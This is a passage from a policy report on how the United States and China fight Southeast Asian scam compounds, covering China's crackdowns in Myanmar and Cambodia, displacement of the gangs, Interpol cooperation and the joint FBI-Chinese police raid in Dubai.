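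Jiang's remedy was the International Alliance Combating Telecom and Cyber Fraud, which opened in Lianyungang, in eastern China, on 10 September, the day after the action against Xinbi. He had invited every country to join, share intelligence and take part in joint operations, according to Xinhua's *China to initiate international alliance against telecom, online fraud* (2026).

The alliance's powers remain vague. In their joint statement, the founders call for a more "action-oriented" intergovernmental body based on international conventions. 李 and 朱 (2026), in *国际打击电信网络诈骗联盟成立*, add that it should have "a certain" capacity for operations and coordination. That could mean an office that forwards requests or a team that plans raids. Their account of the statement mentions no deadlines for members or penalties for ignoring a request.

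Xinhua's *China-initiated international alliance to combat telecom, cyber fraud established* (2026) names China, Vietnam, Laos, Kenya, Cambodia, Pakistan and Russia among the alliance's 46 founders, but does not list the other founders or the 34 observers. The United States is probably in neither group, because the article praises the Dubai raids with American police and would very likely have mentioned American membership.

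### What falls between the two coalitions

Separate coalitions can reach more of the fraud industry than either power could alone. The United States has the dollar, Tether's cooperation and the AI companies that can see inside scammers' accounts. China's police work with Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia. Host countries can accept help from both, and Olson advises them to do so as long as they avoid alienating either.

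Uncoordinated pressure has already produced raids. In November 2025 Myanmar's military and an allied militia raided Shwe Kokko and said they had detained 1,106 foreigners from 22 countries in three days. Mark Farmaner, director of the campaign group Burma Campaign UK, told Toh that China and the United States seemed to be acting independently, and that Chinese pressure and American sanctions together had panicked the militia's leader and the military. Farmaner also called the raids a farce, because the raiders had been profiting from the town, and pointed to reports that key people had left after a warning. A host country can satisfy both powers with one raid made for show, but this would be harder if the FBI and the MPS compared lists of who had escaped.

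The two countries also hold different evidence, with seized phones and returned suspects in China and victims' complaints in the United States. A prosecutor may need both kinds to connect a particular boss with a particular victim.

The gangs can also move between the coalitions. In the week of the Thai summit, UNODC warned that criminals were responding to raids by moving to other parts of the world or working on a smaller scale, according to the AP report. At the launch of China's alliance, Cambodian interior ministry official Ouch Channora said that when police destroy a gang in one country, it moves to another and carries on (卢, 2026, *让跨国电诈无处遁形！中国发起成立国际打击电信网络诈骗联盟*). Officials in both networks therefore know that gangs relocate, but those in each network see only part of the movement.

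Some victims are of little interest to either the United States or China. The scammers in OpenAI's "Date Bait" case defrauded young Indonesian men, so Chinese and American detectives would have had little reason to investigate. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not automatically help those men unless it covered gangs based on where they worked rather than whom they defrauded.

Olson worries more about the two powers competing for influence over the region's police. Chinese companies have built a surveillance grid in Bangkok and the Laotian police ministry's internet network, while the United States promotes open systems with private encryption. He expects Southeast Asian governments to balance the two powers, which he thinks will further fragment the campaign against the scammers and may let them win. He offers no case in which incompatible systems let a gang escape, so the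 size of this effect is a guess. The Madagascar arrests are firmer evidence of a loss from running separate campaigns, because American investigators helped with the raids but China got the suspects.

### Interpol as common ground

The two governments already take part in some of the same police work through Interpol, the international police organisation.

| Arrangement | United States | China | Countries with the big compounds | What the participants do |
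|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK memorandum | Yes | No | None | Share information and decide who prosecutes |
| Lancang-Mekong centre | No | Leads it | Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | Share intelligence, raid compounds and return suspects |
| China's anti-fraud alliance | Probably not | Leads it | Cambodia and Laos, at least | Not yet clear |
| Interpol's Operation First Light 2026 | Yes | Yes, and pays for it | Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar | Exchange intelligence, make arrests at home and block payments |

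Interpol's staff pass on requests and coordinate, while each country's police make the arrests. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) reports that police in 97 countries and territories made 5,811 arrests, blocked 31,014 bank accounts and identified more than 142,000 victims during Operation First Light, which ran from mid-January to the end of April 2026. China's police ministry, the MPS, funded the operation, which also protected people in other countries. The funding also earns China goodwill. Zhao's *International anti-telecom fraud alliance launched in China* (2026) reports that Interpol's secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, acknowledged Interpol's partnership with China against fraud at the alliance's launch.

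The United States and China appear on the same list of participants, but that does not mean their police worked together. Interpol's examples come from Eswatini, Thailand, Singapore, Oman, Macao and Palau, and none describes a case that the FBI and the MPS shared. Taiwan, which is among the region's heaviest losers to fraud, is not on the list. It is not a member of Interpol, and Beijing opposes its joining.

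Interpol's most useful contribution may be I-GRIP, its system for stopping payments. When a victim reports a transfer, police can use I-GRIP to ask their counterparts abroad to block the money before the thieves move it on. In one case a Singapore trading company paid criminals posing as a supplier, and police in Singapore and Oman blocked $6.6 million. Such a request reveals little beyond an account and a sum, so rivals can make one without exposing their sources. I-GRIP helps less with pig-butchering scams, which victims tend to notice too late.

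Interpol could publish how many stop-payment requests American and Chinese police send each other and how often the money is still in the account when the reply comes. If the two police forces rarely use the system, they could use it more without a new agreement.

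## What China's crackdowns in Southeast Asia achieved

Between 2023 and 2026, China got Myanmar's generals, a rebel army in Myanmar, Thailand and Cambodia to act against scam compounds, although few of them trusted Beijing and some were fighting one another. Supporters of cooperation can point to tens of thousands of arrests. Critics answer that the gangs moved on and found new victims, many of them American. Both can be right, because a raid can put one gang in prison and drive another abroad, so the dispute is over how much fraud the campaigns ended and how much they displaced.

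### Kokang, 2023

Kokang is a mostly ethnic Chinese district of northern Myanmar that borders China's Yunnan province. In 2009 the Myanmar military drove out the armed group that ran it, the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army (MNDAA), and left the district to a few families whose militia was loyal to the generals. The main town, Laukkai, filled with casinos and later with scam compounds. By one estimate the gangs held more than 100,000 people there, most of them Chinese. One family, the Mings, took in more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion).

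China wanted its citizens back and an end to the frauds against Chinese people. Myanmar's generals wanted Chinese support but also needed the families' militia. In August 2023 Myanmar's police handed some suspects to Chinese officers at Yangon airport. Jones, in *Asia’s scam menace prompts rare China-Asean-UN unified response*, reports that in September China joined an action plan against the gangs with UNODC and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. These steps left the families in charge.

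On 27 October 2023 the MNDAA and two allied groups launched an offensive. The MNDAA wanted its old territory back, but it also promised to wipe out the scam industry. That promise gave Beijing a reason to tolerate a war on its border, and many observers think it did so for a while.

In November, as the rebels advanced, Chinese police issued warrants for Ming Xuechang, the head of the Ming family, and three of his relatives. Ming reportedly killed himself, and Myanmar handed over the others. In December the police issued warrants for ten more leading figures, including the head of the Bai family. The families lost Laukkai to the rebels in January 2024, which gave Myanmar's generals less reason to protect them. Later that month the generals sent the head of the Bai family and nine other suspects to China.

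By late November 2023 China had received about 31,000 suspects from northern Myanmar. In September 2025 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced 11 members of the Ming gang to death. China executed them in January 2026 and four members of the Bai gang soon afterwards. *Chinese police dismantle transnational fraud ring with 257 suspects detained* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, credits joint operations by China and Myanmar with breaking up Kokang's four major gangs, but does not mention the rebels who captured the gangs' town.

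The Kokang campaign was the most complete, since the bosses lost their freedom, their buildings and their protectors within about three months. But it took a war, and Beijing did not control the army that won it, the MNDAA. In 2024 the MNDAA went on to capture Lashio, a much larger city, against Beijing's wishes. China closed border crossings and pressed the rebels until they gave the city back in April 2025.

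### Myawaddy, 2025

Myawaddy, the district that contains KK Park and Shwe Kokko, lies on Myanmar's border with Thailand, far from China. Its compounds survived the fall of Laukkai, but they became a political problem for Beijing and Bangkok when a gang there kidnapped an actor.

In December 2024 Wang Xing, a Chinese actor who had mostly played minor roles, answered a casting notice in an actors' chat group. The recruiter claimed to represent a Thai entertainment company. On 3 January 2025 a car took Wang from Bangkok airport to the border, where armed men moved him to another vehicle and took him into Myanmar. Gangs sold him three times in four days. One gang shaved his head and trained him to defraud people by text message. That gang turned down a ransom, saying it needed workers rather than money.

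Police in Shanghai told Wang's girlfriend that they could not act because he had disappeared abroad. She appealed on Chinese social media, and film stars shared her appeal. The Karen National Army, the militia that protects Shwe Kokko, handed him over on 7 January after talks with Thai and Myanmar officials. Other Chinese families then drew up a list of well over a thousand missing people. Their relatives had no public following, so the families had to rely on the outcry over Wang.

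Thailand wanted its Chinese tourists back, so on 5 February it cut off electricity, internet and fuel to five areas of Myanmar, including some that the militias controlled. Some compounds switched to generators, but the militias did not want to become the next target and began to let people go. The German broadcaster DW put the number released at around 7,000 that spring, and by 14 March China had flown home 2,876 Chinese nationals as fraud suspects.

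The compounds recovered within months. Many replaced the Thai internet cables with Starlink satellite terminals. In October 2025 Myanmar's military, which hoped an upcoming election would win it recognition abroad, moved into KK Park, one of the compounds. It reported seizing 30 Starlink terminals and detaining more than 2,000 people. More than 1,500 others, from 28 countries, fled across the river to Thailand. By November the military said it had demolished 101 of the 148 buildings it had counted there.

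The raid on Shwe Kokko followed in November 2025, and Thailand sent its founder, She Zhijiang, to China the same month. Thai police had arrested him in Bangkok in August 2022 on a Chinese warrant, and he had fought extradition for three years, claiming that he had once spied for China. But the scammers kept operating after the buildings were demolished, according to a June 2026 report by the Thai news site Prachatai.

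### Cambodia and Laos, 2025 and 2026

Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds* reports that Beijing turned to Cambodia after the Kokang gangs collapsed or moved. Fear of kidnapping was keeping Chinese tourists away from Cambodia too. But China was only one source of pressure. The United States imposed sanctions on Cambodian tycoons and charged Chen Zhi, whom Cambodia sent to China in January 2026. South Korea protested after the death of a Korean student. During a border war, Thailand bombed several Cambodian casinos and hotels that it called scam centres, according to CSIS's *From Fraud to the Frontlines*. No one can say how much of Cambodia's response was due to China.

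The Cambodian government began its crackdown in July 2025. By March 2026 it said that more than 210,000 suspected foreign scammers had left voluntarily and that it had deported another 30,000, according to DW's *Has Cambodia really cut cybercrime by half?* (2026). Prime Minister Hun Manet proposed a law that would make landlords and recruiters responsible for scams, with fines of up to $1,000 per illegal worker. In August his government said that no scam compounds remained, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026).

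Amnesty International identified 86 scam compounds operating in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026). AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) adds that Cambodian authorities had intervened at only 24 of them. The rise from 53 to 86 does not prove that the industry grew, since Amnesty may have become better at finding sites and large compounds were splitting into smaller ones. The number of interventions is stronger evidence of the crackdown's limits, because it shows that authorities had not intervened at most known sites nine months after the crackdown began.

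The Cambodian government could in principle have dealt with the remaining compounds by August. But on 22 September, after an operation against scam centres in Phnom Penh, journalists at the city's police headquarters were trying out AI image software. The claim that no compounds remain may be true only in the sense that the gangs now work from flats and hotels instead.

Independent evidence on Laos is thinner. In August 2024 the Lao authorities ordered scam gangs to leave the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, a casino enclave on the Mekong, and Chinese and Lao police raided sites there. In a 2026 case, police in Jilin, a province in north-eastern China, investigated a ring spread across several countries that defrauded elderly people through fake investment apps and handled a suspected 6 billion yuan ($888 million). From July they arrested 101 people in Jilin, and police in Laos, Singapore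 and Cambodia helped catch another 156.

### Arrests, buildings and money

The campaigns look most successful when governments count people, and less so when outsiders count buildings.

| Campaign | What pushed the local side to act | Arrests and returns | Compounds closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokang, 2023–24 | Chinese warrants and a rebel offensive | About 31,000 suspects returned by November 2023; leading families tried in China | The gangs lost Laukkai |
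| Myawaddy, 2025 | Wang Xing's kidnapping, Thai power cuts, Chinese and American pressure | About 7,000 people released in spring; more than 2,000 detained at KK Park | At least 101 buildings demolished at KK Park, by the military's count |
| Cambodia, 2025–26 | China, the United States, South Korea and the war with Thailand | 30,000 deported and 210,000 departed, by the government's count | All, says the government; Amnesty found action at 24 of 86 sites |
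| Laos, 2024–26 | Mainly China | Part of the 156 arrests outside China in the Jilin case | No reliable count |

Even the Chinese arrest totals are uncertain. Yang reported that 58,000 suspects had reached China through international cooperation since 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the ministry's other figures of more than 8,000 people from Southeast Asian scam centres in 2025 and more than 20,000 suspects from Southeast Asia and elsewhere by September 2026. Xinhua's *China's telecom fraud cases fall for 8 straight months* (2026), on the same press conference, gives the 58,000 without a starting date, so the count may well begin with the Kokang handovers.

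The number of arrests is also a poor measure of how much fraud has stopped. If police arrest a captive worker who was messaging strangers for a gang, a recruiter can replace that worker within weeks. Closing a compound does the gang more harm, since it loses equipment, conversations in progress and perhaps its protection. Neither the number of arrests nor the number of closures measures what victims lost, and none of the governments has published an estimate of how much its campaign reduced the thefts.

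The worldwide estimates do not help much either. In 2026 the UN human rights office published a figure of about $64 billion a year. This is probably the same number as an estimate of $63.9 billion for 2023 that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission attributes to experts convened by the U.S. Institute of Peace. If so, it predates nearly all of these campaigns. UNODC's regional estimate at least tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026), but a change of method may account for part of the rise.

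### Chinese cases and American losses

The best evidence that the campaigns helped Chinese people comes from China's Ministry of Public Security (MPS). In June 2026 Zhu Lei, a senior official in the ministry's criminal investigation bureau, said that reported telecom and online fraud cases had fallen year on year in each of the eight months since October 2025.

The ministry did not give the size of the fall, and a drop of 1% each month would fit Zhu's description. The timing also weakens the case that the crackdown in Kokang caused the fall. If the run of monthly declines began in October 2025, then September 2025 presumably had at least as many cases as September 2024, although Laukkai had fallen long before. The raids of late 2025 fit the timing better, but cases began to fall in the same month as the raid on KK Park, too early for that raid to explain much of the decline.

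Losses can also rise while the number of cases falls. HKCNA's *中國電詐案件發案已連續8個月同比下降* (2026) reports the ministry's finding that about a quarter of cases are scams that promise victims commission for placing fake online orders, while fake investments account for about 40% of losses. If police stopped many small fake-order scams while investment gangs found a few more rich victims, cases would fall and losses would rise.

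American figures measure money but run only to the end of 2025, so they overlap with the Chinese run by just three months. According to the FBI's annual reports, Americans reported these losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, the category closest to the compounds' main business:

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0.9 billion | |
| 2022 | $2.6 billion | $1.7 billion |
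| 2023 | $3.9 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 2024 | $5.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2025 | $7.2 billion | $1.4 billion |

Americans did not share in any Chinese improvement before 2026. Their losses grew most in 2024, the first full year after the fall of Laukkai, which would fit gangs switching from Chinese to American targets. But their losses had grown almost as much in 2022, when the gangs in Kokang were operating undisturbed, and growth slowed in 2025, as the crackdowns spread. The table is consistent with some switching, but it does not show a sudden, large shift to American targets.

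### Where the gangs went

Analysts who follow the gangs are more confident. At an event in July 2026, several said that syndicates had turned increasingly from Chinese victims to Americans after Beijing's 2023 crackdown, according to Quaggin (2026), *China’s cyberscam crackdown pushed syndicates to target Americans*. Sue-Lin Wong, who hosts a podcast on the industry, compared it to "whack-a-mole". She also said that China had a head start in protecting its citizens. This is a slightly different explanation, since better protection at home could turn the gangs towards Americans even without raids abroad.

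A case in Vietnam is the clearest evidence that gangs moved to new places. In October 2026 police in Thanh Hoa province charged 88 foreigners, most of them Chinese, over romance scams run from a hotel that the group had rented since June. *Cambodia’s Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry’s Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that their equipment and data had come from Cambodia. The group targeted people in Japan, China, Taiwan, the United States, India and South Korea, but avoided Vietnamese victims and staff to escape notice. The police put its takings at almost $2 million. This suggests that gangs choose victims partly to avoid the attention of local police, though this one was still targeting people in China.

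Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for suspected cybercrime in the first months of 2026. Researchers attributed the rise in arrests to syndicates leaving Cambodia and Myanmar, but police may also have been looking harder. American and Chinese police have each announced raids in Madagascar, where Chinese bosses recruited Ugandans who had worked in Southeast Asian compounds. Telegram adverts in autumn 2026 sought "models" for video calls in Pakistan, Vietnam and Malaysia.

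Scam gangs can move cheaply because a new gang no longer needs its own technicians and launderers. Ngo Minh Hieu, a Vietnamese anti-scam investigator, told Le that a 15-person operation in Vietnam would cost less than $4,000 to start. Its founders can rent laundering services, scripts and lists of targets through Telegram and buy used phones. Delphine Schantz of UNODC compared the business to corporate franchising, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*. After one operation closes, its suppliers can equip another.

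Humanity Research Consultancy, a British organisation that studies the scam industry, has seen more scam managers post CVs since a crackdown on Chinese-language recruitment channels on Telegram. The CVs list the languages they speak, the markets they have targeted and the size of their teams. These managers appear to want the same job elsewhere after their employers closed.

Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, concludes that the crackdowns have mostly displaced the industry rather than disrupted it for long. But the industry had already spread before the largest crackdowns. INTERPOL (2025) found, in notices from the five years to March 2025, that traffickers had taken 74% of known victims to Southeast Asia and about a quarter elsewhere. In April 2025, UNODC attributed the spread partly to "a natural expansion as the industry grows". Cambodia's crackdown began that July.

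### What else could explain the pattern

Fraud cases in China could have fallen and American losses risen even if every raid had failed. China was also making its own people harder to defraud. The MPS and the industry ministry have blocked the installation of 64,000 apps linked to fraud, and police run campaigns that warn the public. Meanwhile, AI translation made foreigners easier to reach. More Americans may also have bought cryptocurrency or become more willing to report a loss. From 2024 to the end of 2025, the FBI's Operation Level Up warned more than 8,000 people that they were being defrauded, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, and some of them presumably then filed a complaint.

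The FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, only about 4% of total losses. But a victim can't tell whether software translated a friendly message, so the figure mostly captures uses that people notice, such as cloned voices. Lucente points out that police and victim records are not designed to capture AI use, and that no one has systematic evidence of how much it helps criminals.

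| Explanation | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Raids abroad moved the gangs | Foreign losses jump in the months after a raid, and the same gangs' wallets, phones or scripts turn up in the new cases |
| Better protection inside China | Chinese losses fall for scams run from inside China too, with no jump at the date of a raid |
| AI translation | Losses rise gradually in many languages, including among victims of gangs that no one has raided |
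| Ordinary growth | Foreign losses keep rising at the rate they had before 2023 |
| More reporting | Complaints to the FBI rise faster than payments into known scam wallets |

As a first step, the MPS and the FBI, which now reports once a year, would both publish monthly cases and losses by type of fraud. They would also need to follow particular gangs. If a gang's records show it defrauding people in Shanghai in summer 2023 and in Ohio the following spring, it switched victims. The FBI has the Ohio complaints, and the MPS may have the gang's phones.

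Displacement can also be partial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raid cuts Chinese losses by $1 billion a year and American losses then rise by $900 million, of which $500 million would have come anyway. The raid moved $400 million of fraud to Americans, but total losses are $600 million lower than they would have been. Chinese and American police would judge the raid differently because it helped Chinese victims and harmed American ones. With advance warning of a raid, American banks could watch for new scam accounts.

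### What happened to the freed workers

When the Cambodian compounds closed, thousands of foreign workers were stranded on the streets of Phnom Penh without money, and often without passports. The government charged them $10 for each day they had overstayed their visas (Mahtani 2026, *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions*). The country's only shelter for trafficking victims was full, with hundreds on its waiting list. Amnesty interviewed 73 people who had left compounds and judged all of them to be trafficking victims, but found that the authorities treated such people as illegal migrants and often detained them. Cambodia's interior ministry rejects this and says it has rescued workers and sent them home "with the utmost care".

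Leaving workers stranded is bad for them and for the crackdown. Mark Taylor, a consultant who led an American-funded anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, told Le that scam bosses were trying to rehire stranded workers because they already had the skills. Some of the Ugandans who later went to Madagascar had first returned home, but debt drove them back. Flights home and help with debts might do as much to prevent displacement as another raid.

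China brought its own citizens home much faster, but it counts them as fraud suspects, and the published totals do not separate people who chose the work from those sold by traffickers. Wang Xing was freed while still in training, but if he had been there until the February releases, he could have come home as one of the 2,876 suspects. In August 2026, Shanghai prosecutors charged 17 members of a trafficking ring whose victims included Wang.

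### Why China's power limits the comparison

China had far more power than any of its partners. It could close the border crossings that the Kokang rebels relied on, and its tourists matter greatly to Thailand's economy. Myanmar's generals need its weapons and diplomatic support, and Cambodia relies on its investment. A host that refused to help risked losing much more than it gained from the scam compounds. Neither Washington nor Beijing could force the other to help in this way, since each can retaliate.

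China's partners also conceded little, since most of the people they handed over were Chinese citizens or, in Kokang, militia leaders who had lost their territory. Cooperation between the FBI and the MPS would require harder concessions, such as sharing evidence about well-connected people at home or information that reveals how an agency works.

Despite this power, China mostly got what was easy to deliver. Analysts told DW that operators in Cambodia often learned of raids in advance, moved their equipment and left junior staff for the police to find. Julia Dickson of CSIS, a Washington think tank, called most of the Cambodian crackdowns "quite performative", the Miami Herald reported. Jacob Sims, a visiting fellow at Harvard, said Cambodia would first have to hold its own elite to account. Beijing has put Chinese bosses on trial but has shown less interest in pursuing the Cambodian politicians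 who rented them the buildings.

Cambodia is also where Chinese and American pressure came closest to a joint effort, although the two governments did not plan it. By July 2026, when Hun Manet promised to make the country "not worth staying" for scammers, he faced demands from both (South China Morning Post, *Hun Manet vows to make Cambodia ‘not worth staying’ for scammers*, 2026). Compounds that had operated for years emptied within months.

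## What the joint operation in Dubai shows

In Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), American and Chinese police went further than in Cambodia and took part in the same operation. In late April 2026 Dubai's police raided nine scam centres, and the three governments announced 276 arrests. So American and Chinese police can work together, at least when a third country makes the arrests. It is harder to tell how closely they worked, because nobody has published what the Chinese officers did.

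### From American complaints to nine raids

The fullest account is the Justice Department's announcement, republished by the IRS as *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). FBI agents in San Diego opened the case in 2025, after identifying several companies that ran cryptocurrency investment frauds. They found victims across the United States through complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, interviewed them and studied their payments. Meta supplied information that the Justice Department called critical but did not describe. Agents used this information and the payment records to trace the frauds to Dubai, according to The Record's *US, China partner on scam center takedown in Dubai* (2026).

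Investigators traced the scheme to three businesses, the Ko Thet Company, Sanduo Group and Giant Company. Security Boulevard's *FBI and International Agencies Shut Down Scam Centers, Arrest 276 People* (2026) reports, citing court records, that it ran from at least 2024 until March 2026. The scammers sometimes passed off photographs of models as their own, and they steered victims to two fake trading platforms, CoinswiftTrading and SwiftLedger.

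In March 2026 a grand jury in San Diego indicted Thet Min Nyi and a co-defendant, who is still at large, for conspiracy to commit wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and conspiracy to launder money. Prosecutors describe Thet Min Nyi, a Burmese man, as a manager and recruiter for the Ko Thet Company. In April they charged three Indonesians, Wiliang Awang, Andreas Chandra and Lisa Mariam, and another fugitive with wire fraud conspiracy at the other two companies. None of the defendants had gone to trial when prosecutors announced the case on 29 April.

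The raids took place the week before that announcement. Dubai's police arrested 275 people, including Thet Min Nyi, Chandra and Mariam, and Thai police arrested Awang in Thailand.

### What each police force did

The FBI found the American victims and built the American case. The Dubai police ran the raids and, according to Gulf Today (2026), said they had directed the operation while the partners shared intelligence in real time. The Dubai police had also been investigating the centres, in what the Justice Department called a "parallel investigation". The two inquiries may have begun separately, but police in Dubai and Thailand coordinated their arrests and the FBI had charges ready, so the raids went beyond parallel enforcement.

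Public accounts of the operation give almost no detail about China's contribution. The Justice Department named the MPS once, in the opening sentence of its announcement, as a partner in "unprecedented cooperation". It later thanked Meta and three branches of the Thai police for specific help. In remarks that Dubai's police published, the FBI praised its partnership with the UAE and the Chinese police praised international cooperation in general, but neither mentioned the other.

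The ministry made its own announcement on 17 May, more than three weeks after the raids. Xinhua's *China, US, UAE police launch first joint crackdown on cross-border telecom fraud* (2026) summarises the announcement, which covered nine fraud dens, 276 suspects, and victims whom scammers had lured into false romances and fake cryptocurrency projects. The ministry called the operation a major achievement for Chinese police but did not describe their work. When Winter asked the Chinese embassy in Washington about joint police operations, a spokesperson said that dialogue was better than military force but did not answer her question.

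The ministry may have sent officers to Dubai or passed the FBI information about the gangs. Or it may have dealt only with the Dubai police, in which case Dubai worked separately with each country, and the FBI and the ministry hardly needed to speak to each other. The FBI told Winter that the three forces had worked together, and it had little reason to share credit with a rival that had done nothing. But the raids came shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing, as Zhou points out in *US and China in ‘unprecedented’ cooperation against scam centres in Dubai*, so both governments also wanted good news. The San Diego case may settle the matter, because if prosecutors rely on Chinese evidence at a trial, they will have to show it to the defence.

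### Two names and several totals

Dubai's police called the operation "Tri-Force Sentinel". Emirates247's *Dubai Police bust international fraud network in joint operation* (2026) calls it "Triple Force Guardian", probably another translation of the same Arabic name. In late May the FBI told Fox News about "Operation Sand Dollar" in Dubai, part of a wider campaign against scam compounds called Operation Blackout. The FBI's later figures for Dubai were higher, and in September Patel gave the Senate Judiciary Committee only totals for the whole campaign, according to IANS's *FBI says it seized $17 billion in scam raids* (2026).

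| Who gave the figures, and when (2026) | Sites raided | Arrests | Money seized | Workers freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai Police, 28 April | 9 | 276, one of them in Thailand | Not given | Not given |
| Justice Department, 29 April | At least 9 | At least 276: 275 in Dubai, 1 in Thailand | Not given | Not given |
| MPS, 17 May | 9 | 276 | Not given | Not given |
| FBI to Fox News, late May | 9 | 275 in Dubai | No separate figure for Dubai | No separate figure for Dubai |
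| FBI to Winter, August | 1 | 300 | $300 million | Thousands |
| Patel to the Senate, September | 1 | No separate figure | No separate figure | No separate figure |

These accounts almost certainly describe one operation. Fox News links the name Sand Dollar to nine sites and 275 arrests in Dubai, which matches the April announcements. The arrests came in April, although Winter's article puts the raids in May, the month of the Chinese announcement.

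The 300 arrests and thousands of freed workers attributed to the Dubai operation are probably totals for the wider campaign. Patel told Fox News that the FBI had arrested "nearly 300 people" and helped free nearly 2,000 trafficked workers, but he was speaking of Dubai and the Prince Group case together. The figure of 300 could also be 276 rounded up.

The $300 million seizure is harder to explain. The FBI alleged that each of the nine sites took in about $6 million a year, or $54 million a year in total. At that rate, the gangs would have taken in roughly $120 million if they operated from the start of 2024 through March 2026. Police would then have seized two and a half times as much as the gangs stole there. The gangs may have earned far more than the FBI alleged, or the seizure may include money from other places. Until the FBI explains the figure, it is poor evidence of what the raids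 recovered.

The FBI also told Fox News that the UAE would extradite six of the people arrested in Dubai. Prosecutors in San Diego had charged six people, but Dubai's police had caught only three of them. Thai police had caught one, and two were missing. Even if both fugitives had turned up in Dubai, the UAE would have held only five of the six. Either prosecutors planned to charge someone else or the FBI confused the number of people charged with the number it expected to receive.

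Patel said the whole campaign had seized $17 billion, and *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026) still gave nearly the same figure in late November. Most of it is the 127,000 bitcoin that American authorities took in the Prince Group case, possibly worth more than $15 billion at the time, according to Fox News. Even if police did seize $300 million in Dubai, that would be less than 2% of the total.

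This report uses the April figures, which give an average of about 31 arrests per site, a tenth of the staff of the Myanmar company whose floor plans survivors drew. The sites were the size of an ordinary office, but some of the people inside may still have been captives. All three governments counted everyone they arrested as a suspect, and The Record noted that the Justice Department did not explain the status of those arrested.

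### The working groups

The raids were the most visible result of a wider arrangement between the FBI and the MPS, which consists of monthly visits and four working groups, on fraud, crimes against children, drugs and fugitives. Patel insists that information flows both ways, but neither side publishes how many leads it sends or receives, so outsiders cannot check his claim.

Winter writes that the relationship began with Trump's visit to China in May 2025 and that Patel then went there twice. But Trump made that visit in May 2026, after the Dubai raids, so it cannot have started the relationship. Autumn 2025 is a better starting point. According to a Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025), Patel made an unannounced trip to Beijing in early November, soon after Trump and Xi had met and declared a "consensus" on fentanyl and law enforcement, and stayed for about a day. He went back in July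 2026, which accounts for both trips.

Patel told Winter that the FBI's work with Russia had taken 15 months, and counting back from August 2026 gives May 2025. Winter may have mistaken the date when the FBI began approaching both countries for the date of the visit, but this is a guess.

If the cooperation began in November, the Dubai raids came less than six months later. The FBI in San Diego had opened its case in 2025, possibly before the Chinese police were involved. Adding a partner to an investigation already well under way would be easier than starting one together.

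The group on drugs has produced more results inside China. According to an internal FBI memo that Winter saw, cooperation with the MPS led to operations against Chinese pharmaceutical companies in 2026. Police arrested nine people, closed two chemical plants and three websites, and seized ingredients for fentanyl. Patel has linked this work to a fall in overdose deaths in the United States, but Il Foglio's *Patel’s FBI announces that it has found two new allies* (2026) reports that many experts seriously doubt the connection.

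Still, these operations were a harder test of Beijing than the one in Dubai, because they cost Chinese companies money and mainly benefited Americans. Critics doubt that China would do the same to people who defraud Americans from Chinese cities, and neither government has credited the fraud group with a comparable result. Through the fugitive group, China has returned at least one suspect to the United States, according to Chinese state media.

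Patel met Wang Xiaohong, the Minister of Public Security, in Beijing on 24 July. Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official meets FBI director* (2026) reports that Wang wanted to deepen cooperation on money laundering as well as on the subjects of the four groups. The Straits Times also lists the return of illegal immigrants. Work on money laundering could help fraud victims most, because launderers serve many gangs at once and keep operating after a raid on one scam office.

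There has been little sign of further joint work on fraud since August. In September, the Department of Justice announced the action against the Chinese-run marketplace Xinbi alongside other American agencies. Neither the FBI nor the MPS appears to have announced a second operation like the one in Dubai, even in Madagascar, where both countries' police have been active. Monthly visits may produce shared leads that go unreported, or they may produce very little.

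### Why it worked in Dubai

Il Foglio quotes Patel as saying that success with China "shows what we can achieve with practically anyone". The Dubai operation is weak support for such a broad claim, because the circumstances were unusually favourable.

The most important factor was a host that could carry out the raids itself. Dubai's police controlled the whole city and could raid nine sites in a single sweep. In October 2026 the UAE led another, much larger operation against fraud, with 960 arrests, according to *UAE-led global crackdown uncovers $39 billion in fraud-linked assets, 960 arrested* (Ali, 2026). The UAE also has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and Dubai has a reputation as a financial centre to protect. With the Dubai police in charge, neither the FBI nor the MPS had to take orders from the other or let the other's officers make arrests on its own soil. Each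 could also give sensitive information to Dubai instead of to its rival.

The suspects' nationalities also made it easier for China to cooperate. Dubai's police said most were from Southeast Asia, and the four people whom American prosecutors named are Burmese or Indonesian, so the case did not put a well-known Chinese citizen on trial in California. The FBI has linked compounds in the Middle East to Chinese organised crime, so Chinese bosses may be behind the three companies, but nobody has announced the arrest of one.

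All three forces also regarded the gangs' conduct as criminal, and each could prosecute under its own law. The San Diego charges rest on American complaints, interviews and payment records, plus information from Meta, so prosecutors may never need a Chinese document or witness. As far as has been announced, the United States and China did not have to decide which of them would get a particular suspect. The joint raids avoided two harder forms of cooperation between the two countries, the handover of evidence and the return of suspects.

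The approaching summit gave both governments a reason to complete the operation and announce it. Fudan scholar Wu Xinbo told Global Times that such cooperation is not new and has recovered because Washington knows it needs China in some areas. If he is right, the summit may have mattered less than Patel's word "unprecedented" suggests. A second joint raid at a time of tension would be better evidence that the cooperation can continue without a summit.

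### Cambodia and Myanmar
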